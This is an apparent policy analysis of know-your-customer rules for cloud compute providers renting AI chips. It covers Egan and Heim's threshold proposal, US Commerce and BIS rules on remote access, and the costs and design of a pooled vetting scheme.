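Hackers rent servers too, partly because an attack from a rented machine is harder to trace. A January 2021 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify and record who opens accounts.

Governments also want to know who is training powerful AI models, which might help someone design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Most developers rent them, so the cloud provider may be the first outsider to learn of a large project.

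### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require providers to check any customer whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold. They would measure use in total calculations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reached it without passing the check.

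The check is taken almost unchanged from banking. A provider would record the company's legal form, directors and beneficial owners, verify them against government registers, and ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer would sublet it. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training by a customer that had promised only to run finished models. It would report high-risk customers to the government. The suggested warning signs include inclusion on an official blacklist, unclear funding, directors with ties to research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.

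Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud. A provider can limit or end a rental at any time, whereas the United States can't recall an exported chip. They expected the cost to be low because only a handful of models then exceeded the threshold, and most customers would use either far less computing power than that or far more. But they wrote that the computing power needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a leading model three years later would use 8 to 64 times as much, so the government would have to raise the threshold regularly to keep the number of checks small.

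They drew two warnings from banking. Compliance with American reporting rules stayed low until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their cash into smaller transactions, a practice called structuring.

### From the 2024 proposal to the rule of November 2026

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for sellers of "infrastructure as a service", such as rented servers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their products for large-scale AI training. The Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions and restrict or ban customers from particular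 countries.

The duty to report covered any transaction that a provider knew could result in a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by not asking.

A reseller buys capacity from an American provider and rents it to its own customers. The provider may see only the reseller's account, much as a New York bank may see only the Kenyan bank that holds an account with it, and not a third bank using that account. Checking only the reseller would therefore reveal little about who used the servers, so the proposal required foreign resellers to collect and report information about their customers too.

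The proposal also covered much more than AI. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* says it included services that speed up websites or look up internet addresses, and mentions audits, government approval of each identification program, and civil and criminal penalties. The i2Coalition, a trade body that responded with *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represents mostly small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and sellers of domain names. Such firms are unlikely to have anything like a bank's compliance department.

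The rule seems never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign of a final version since.

Congress took up the export problem separately. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their shipment. It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Two House members introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June (IANS, 2026, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*). It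 would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

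The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of its newer GB200 system, would exceed it. INF Tech's reported 32 GB200 racks total about seven times the limit.

An exporter must be able to produce information about the data center's checks on its customers to show that it had no such knowledge. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

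The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers, but it apparently never became final, so a data center in Malaysia now faces more pressure to identify its customers than one in Virginia.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed the new power, and expresses doubt that existing law supports every part of the rule. A utility built around the rule therefore risks losing part of its demand.

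### How a pooled scheme would work

Suppose a robotics company in Singapore wants to rent 1,200 H100 chips, half from a provider in Malaysia and half from one in Japan. It sends the pool its registration papers, an ownership chart up to its ultimate parent, and a statement of how it plans to use the chips. The pool checks the papers against official registers and compares the names with sanctions and export blacklists.

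The pool also asks whether the company will sublet the chips or train models for anyone else. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule extends to customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries, so checking who owns the customer isn't enough.

With the company's permission, each provider then receives a short result with the ultimate parent's country, the date and source of the check, any blacklist match, and the declared use. Neither provider sees the owners' passports or the detailed training plan. Each decides for itself whether to accept the company. A provider that does so reports the company's chip-hours to the pool every month, and the pool adds them up.

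The regulator receives only conclusions, for example that a customer has passed a threshold, has a new parent company in a restricted country or has refused to name its owners. If it opens an investigation, it can ask for the supporting file.

Egan and Heim propose a more limited scheme, in which each provider checks its own customers and providers share information to identify and stop evasion. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed or built a fuller pool, so the scheme above and most of its likely strengths and weaknesses are inferred from banking.

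### Who would answer for a wrong file

A private pool would not take over a provider's legal duties unless the law provided for it. Under the November rule, those duties fall on the exporter and on whoever possesses the chips afterwards. WilmerHale explains that this can include a data-center operator that had no part in importing them.

The US government can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault. In principle, this makes a shared file riskier for a cloud provider than for a bank, which only has to take reasonable measures to trace owners. But the effect depends on which part of the rule applies.

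The control on data centers already depends on what the supplier knew. The Malaysian provider's chip supplier needed a licence under this control only if it knew that the robotics company had a Chinese parent or was aware of a high probability that it did. A careful pooled check would help the supplier show that it had no such knowledge. The check would not help a supplier that had other reasons for suspicion, such as invoices paid from Shenzhen, and chose to trust the file.

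A separate part of the rule gives suppliers less protection when they make an honest mistake. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppose the pool's file says that a Malaysian data center has an American parent, but that parent sold it to a French group last month. A supplier that relies on the file and ships without a licence has broken the rule, even if it read the file carefully. The error is of the same kind as the one about Ms Keller and Mr Moreau.

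A safe harbour could remove the penalty for such mistakes. The American bank rule offers relief only when another supervised institution is responsible for the check, so a similar rule for cloud computing would require the pool to be supervised first.

Providers might also hesitate to hand over old records. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already made some past rentals illegal, namely those in which a company from a restricted country used more than half of a data center's computing power. It wants the companies involved to report themselves. A data center that once had such a tenant would have good reason not to upload its customer history to a pool that sends conclusions to BIS.

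### Customer overlap and cost

A utility saves money only if its members have customers in common. Egan and Heim observe that developers prefer one large cluster of closely connected chips to several smaller ones, which suggests that many customers will use a single provider for a large training project. Some will use other providers for different work, but the average number of providers per customer is unclear.

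Under the cost formula from Singapore's utility, the pool's savings depend heavily on that average. In an invented example, 400 customers use an average of 1.5 providers each, a check costs $20,000 whether a provider or the pool does it, and providers still repeat a fifth of each check. Each year, the providers avoid $9.6 million of work and the pool spends $8 million on its own checks. That leaves $1.6 million before the cost of building the pool and connecting it to the providers.

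| Change | Work the providers avoid | Cost of the pool's files | Yearly result before set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.6m | $8m | +$1.6m |
| Customers use two providers on average | $12.8m | $8m | +$4.8m |
| Customers use 1.2 providers on average | $7.7m | $8m | −$0.3m |
| Providers repeat half of each check | $6m | $8m | −$2m |
| The pool prepares a file for $15,000 | $9.6m | $6m | +$3.6m |

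Pooled vetting saves nothing once providers repeat a third of the check. If they repeat a fifth, it saves $1.6 million a year, enough to cover only $8 million of set-up costs over five years. Split equally among five providers, the saving would be $320,000 each per year before those costs, which is little to a company that negotiates contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. For a customer spending $50 million, a $20,000 check adds 0.04 percent to the bill.

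Data centers may have more duplicate paperwork than their customers. Under the November rule, a data center that buys servers from three suppliers may have to show all three how it checks its customers. This resembles correspondent banking, the easiest market for Swift's registry. A data center could prepare one file for all its suppliers, and might rather have an independent pool confirm its checks than give each supplier its customer list. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle companies to the information they now need, so a pool would also have to get customers to agree to new terms.

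A small web host that has never traced a company's owners might also save money by paying a pool to do it, even if no other host ever used the file. But this saving comes from outsourcing, which a single vendor could supply without a pool.

### One standard for several providers

Providers should find it easier than banks to agree on what to check. Egan and Heim name only five examples of providers with the most advanced computing power (Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle). The main question under the November rule, where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, is also factual. The answer for the robotics company is the same for every provider, whereas two banks can properly give the same manufacturer different risk ratings.

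Some disagreement would remain even about ownership. The licence requirement depends on where a customer is headquartered, but BIS also expects exporters to learn whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control a data center's customers, directly or indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies with such owners as covered by the licence requirement itself. If a Chinese investor controls the Singapore company but the company's ultimate parent is in Singapore, one provider might accept it and another might insist on a licence. BIS could settle this with guidance, which would help a pool more than months of negotiation between its members.

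The pool would also need to record more than one measure of computing power. BIS measures how fast the rented chips can work, while Egan and Heim count all the calculations they perform. By a common outside estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take 758 H100s about two years at 40 percent of their top speed. A customer renting that many could therefore exceed the export limit on its first day and stay below Egan and Heim's threshold for about two years.

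### Personal data and confidential workloads

Egan and Heim propose that providers collect each owner's full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. In Europe, a pool of these details would have to meet the same GDPR tests as a shared bank register.

Their warning signs are a harder problem because they can be innocent. A director may have good reasons for holding a current post at a Chinese university, for example. If the pool labelled the company high-risk on that basis, every large provider might refuse it at once, as banks might after a shared alert, and the company would have fewer alternatives than one looking for a bank. The pool would do less harm if it reported only the fact and its source and left each provider to decide what the fact meant.

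The customer's intended use is much harder to verify than its ownership. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents them from seeing it. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the number of chips, how they are connected and how long they run, which a provider already knows. These clues can show that a stated purpose is implausible, but they may not distinguish training a model from running it for millions of users, since both can take a lot of computing power.

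Some of these distinctions matter legally under the November rule, which exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A pool can record the customer's promise to do nothing else, but it can't use an ownership chart to check whether the customer keeps that promise.

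Customers may also distrust the pool's owners. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell AI models as well as computing power, so a developer that told a company they jointly owned about its next training run would be giving its plans to competitors. Invidem avoided a similar problem by handling only facts about customers. A compute pool that collects information about intended use would need an independent operator, or at least strict rules on what its owners can see.

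### One customer, several providers

The better argument for a pool is security, since pooling customer records can reveal patterns that no single provider can see. In the example, the robotics company rents 600 H100s from each of two unconnected data centers. Suppose its real parent is in Shenzhen. Each data center provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the export limit, but neither can see that the company has 19 million in total.

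Egan and Heim expected customers to try something similar by splitting a large project into parts that each stay below the threshold, so they wanted providers to share information. They suggested private set intersection, which lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But if the robotics company rents through one subsidiary in Malaysia and another in Japan, the names on the lists won't match. A pool that has traced both subsidiaries to the same parent can connect them.

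The pool would need figures for customers well below the threshold. If providers reported only customers above half the threshold, a company could use 49 percent of it at each of three providers and reach 147 percent unnoticed. If they reported every customer above a tenth, the company would need at least eleven providers to avoid notice. The lower limit would catch more evasion but also put many more ordinary customers' usage in the database.

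This conflicts with saving money, because the pool spends more on the files of customers who use only one provider than it saves. In the cost example, if half the customers use one provider and half use two, leaving out the single-provider customers would raise the yearly saving from $1.6 million to $2.4 million. But the pool can't know in advance which of them will quietly hire a second provider, so it has to include them all.

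Finding the total also doesn't make the arrangement illegal. The November rule adds up computing power within one data center or across "linked" ones that share resources and work as a unified whole. The two unconnected data centers in the example probably don't count as linked unless the company's own software joins them closely enough, and it's unclear how BIS would treat that. A pool could report to BIS that the company had 19 million TPP, but BIS might have to change the rule to restrict the arrangement.

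A pool would still miss the company if it used a provider outside the pool, bought smuggled chips, or hid its parent well enough to pass the pool's checks. Many hackers need only a few servers, far below any threshold for AI training. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that some specialised models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need relatively little computing power.

Splitting a single training run across providers is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. Many small experiments, or the work of running a finished model, are easier to divide. A pool would therefore be most useful against customers who care more about their total computing power than about any single cluster.

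Competition law might hinder pooled vetting, because members would tell one another, or a company they own, how much each customer buys. Egan and Heim cite an earlier statement by the American competition authorities that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. That is encouraging, but a record of every large customer's purchases is more commercially sensitive than a list of attackers. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance and suggest legal protection if necessary. The Cloud Security Act would not clearly provide that protection, since it concerns reports to the government.

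### Three possible designs

A pool could give providers documents, a verified result that protects them from penalties, or a government decision. The table shows how these designs might work, mostly by analogy with banking.

| | Document register | Verified file with a safe harbour | Government licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the customer | Each provider | A supervised operator | A government office |
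| What the provider receives | The customer's papers | The result of the check | A licence number and conditions |
| Who is responsible for a wrong owner | The provider | The operator, if the provider met the conditions | The government or a customer that lied, if the provider kept to the conditions |
| Whether it can reveal split work | Not from documents alone | If providers also report usage | If the licence sets a total limit and providers report usage |
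| Main weakness | Saves little work | Needs a new law and a supervisor | May be slow and reveals customers' plans to the government |

A document register would be the easiest to start, because providers could agree on a form without a new law. But it would cover only the easy part of vetting. Egan and Heim expect companies to have most of their identity papers ready, because their banks ask for the same things. Each provider would still have to trace the owners and judge the intended use, so the share of work repeated would probably be well above one third, the point at which the savings in the invented example disappear.

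The verified file fits the ownership question better. A safe harbour could cover the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters on a stated date, provided the operator had checked named sources and the provider had no reason to doubt the result. It should not cover intended use, because only the provider can see the pattern of use. Legislators would also have to decide how quickly the operator must detect a change of parent, since relying on information that is just a month out of date can lead to export penalties.

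A government licence could offer the strongest protection, because the office that enforces the rule would also have approved the customer. Licensing is impractical for everyone who rents a server but more realistic for 400 very large customers. Even if each application took 50 hours, 400 would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. Compulsory licensing would also bring in customers that would never join a voluntary pool, much as India's law filled its register.

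American policy has not moved clearly in that direction. BIS will grant licences under the November rule case by case, but it licenses chips and the data centers that use them, not individual renters. The rule also abolished a program that let BIS approve data centers in advance, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a remaining exception for certain preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Licensing individual customers would require much less paperwork than that draft would have, but foreign customers would have to be willing to show their plans to the US government.
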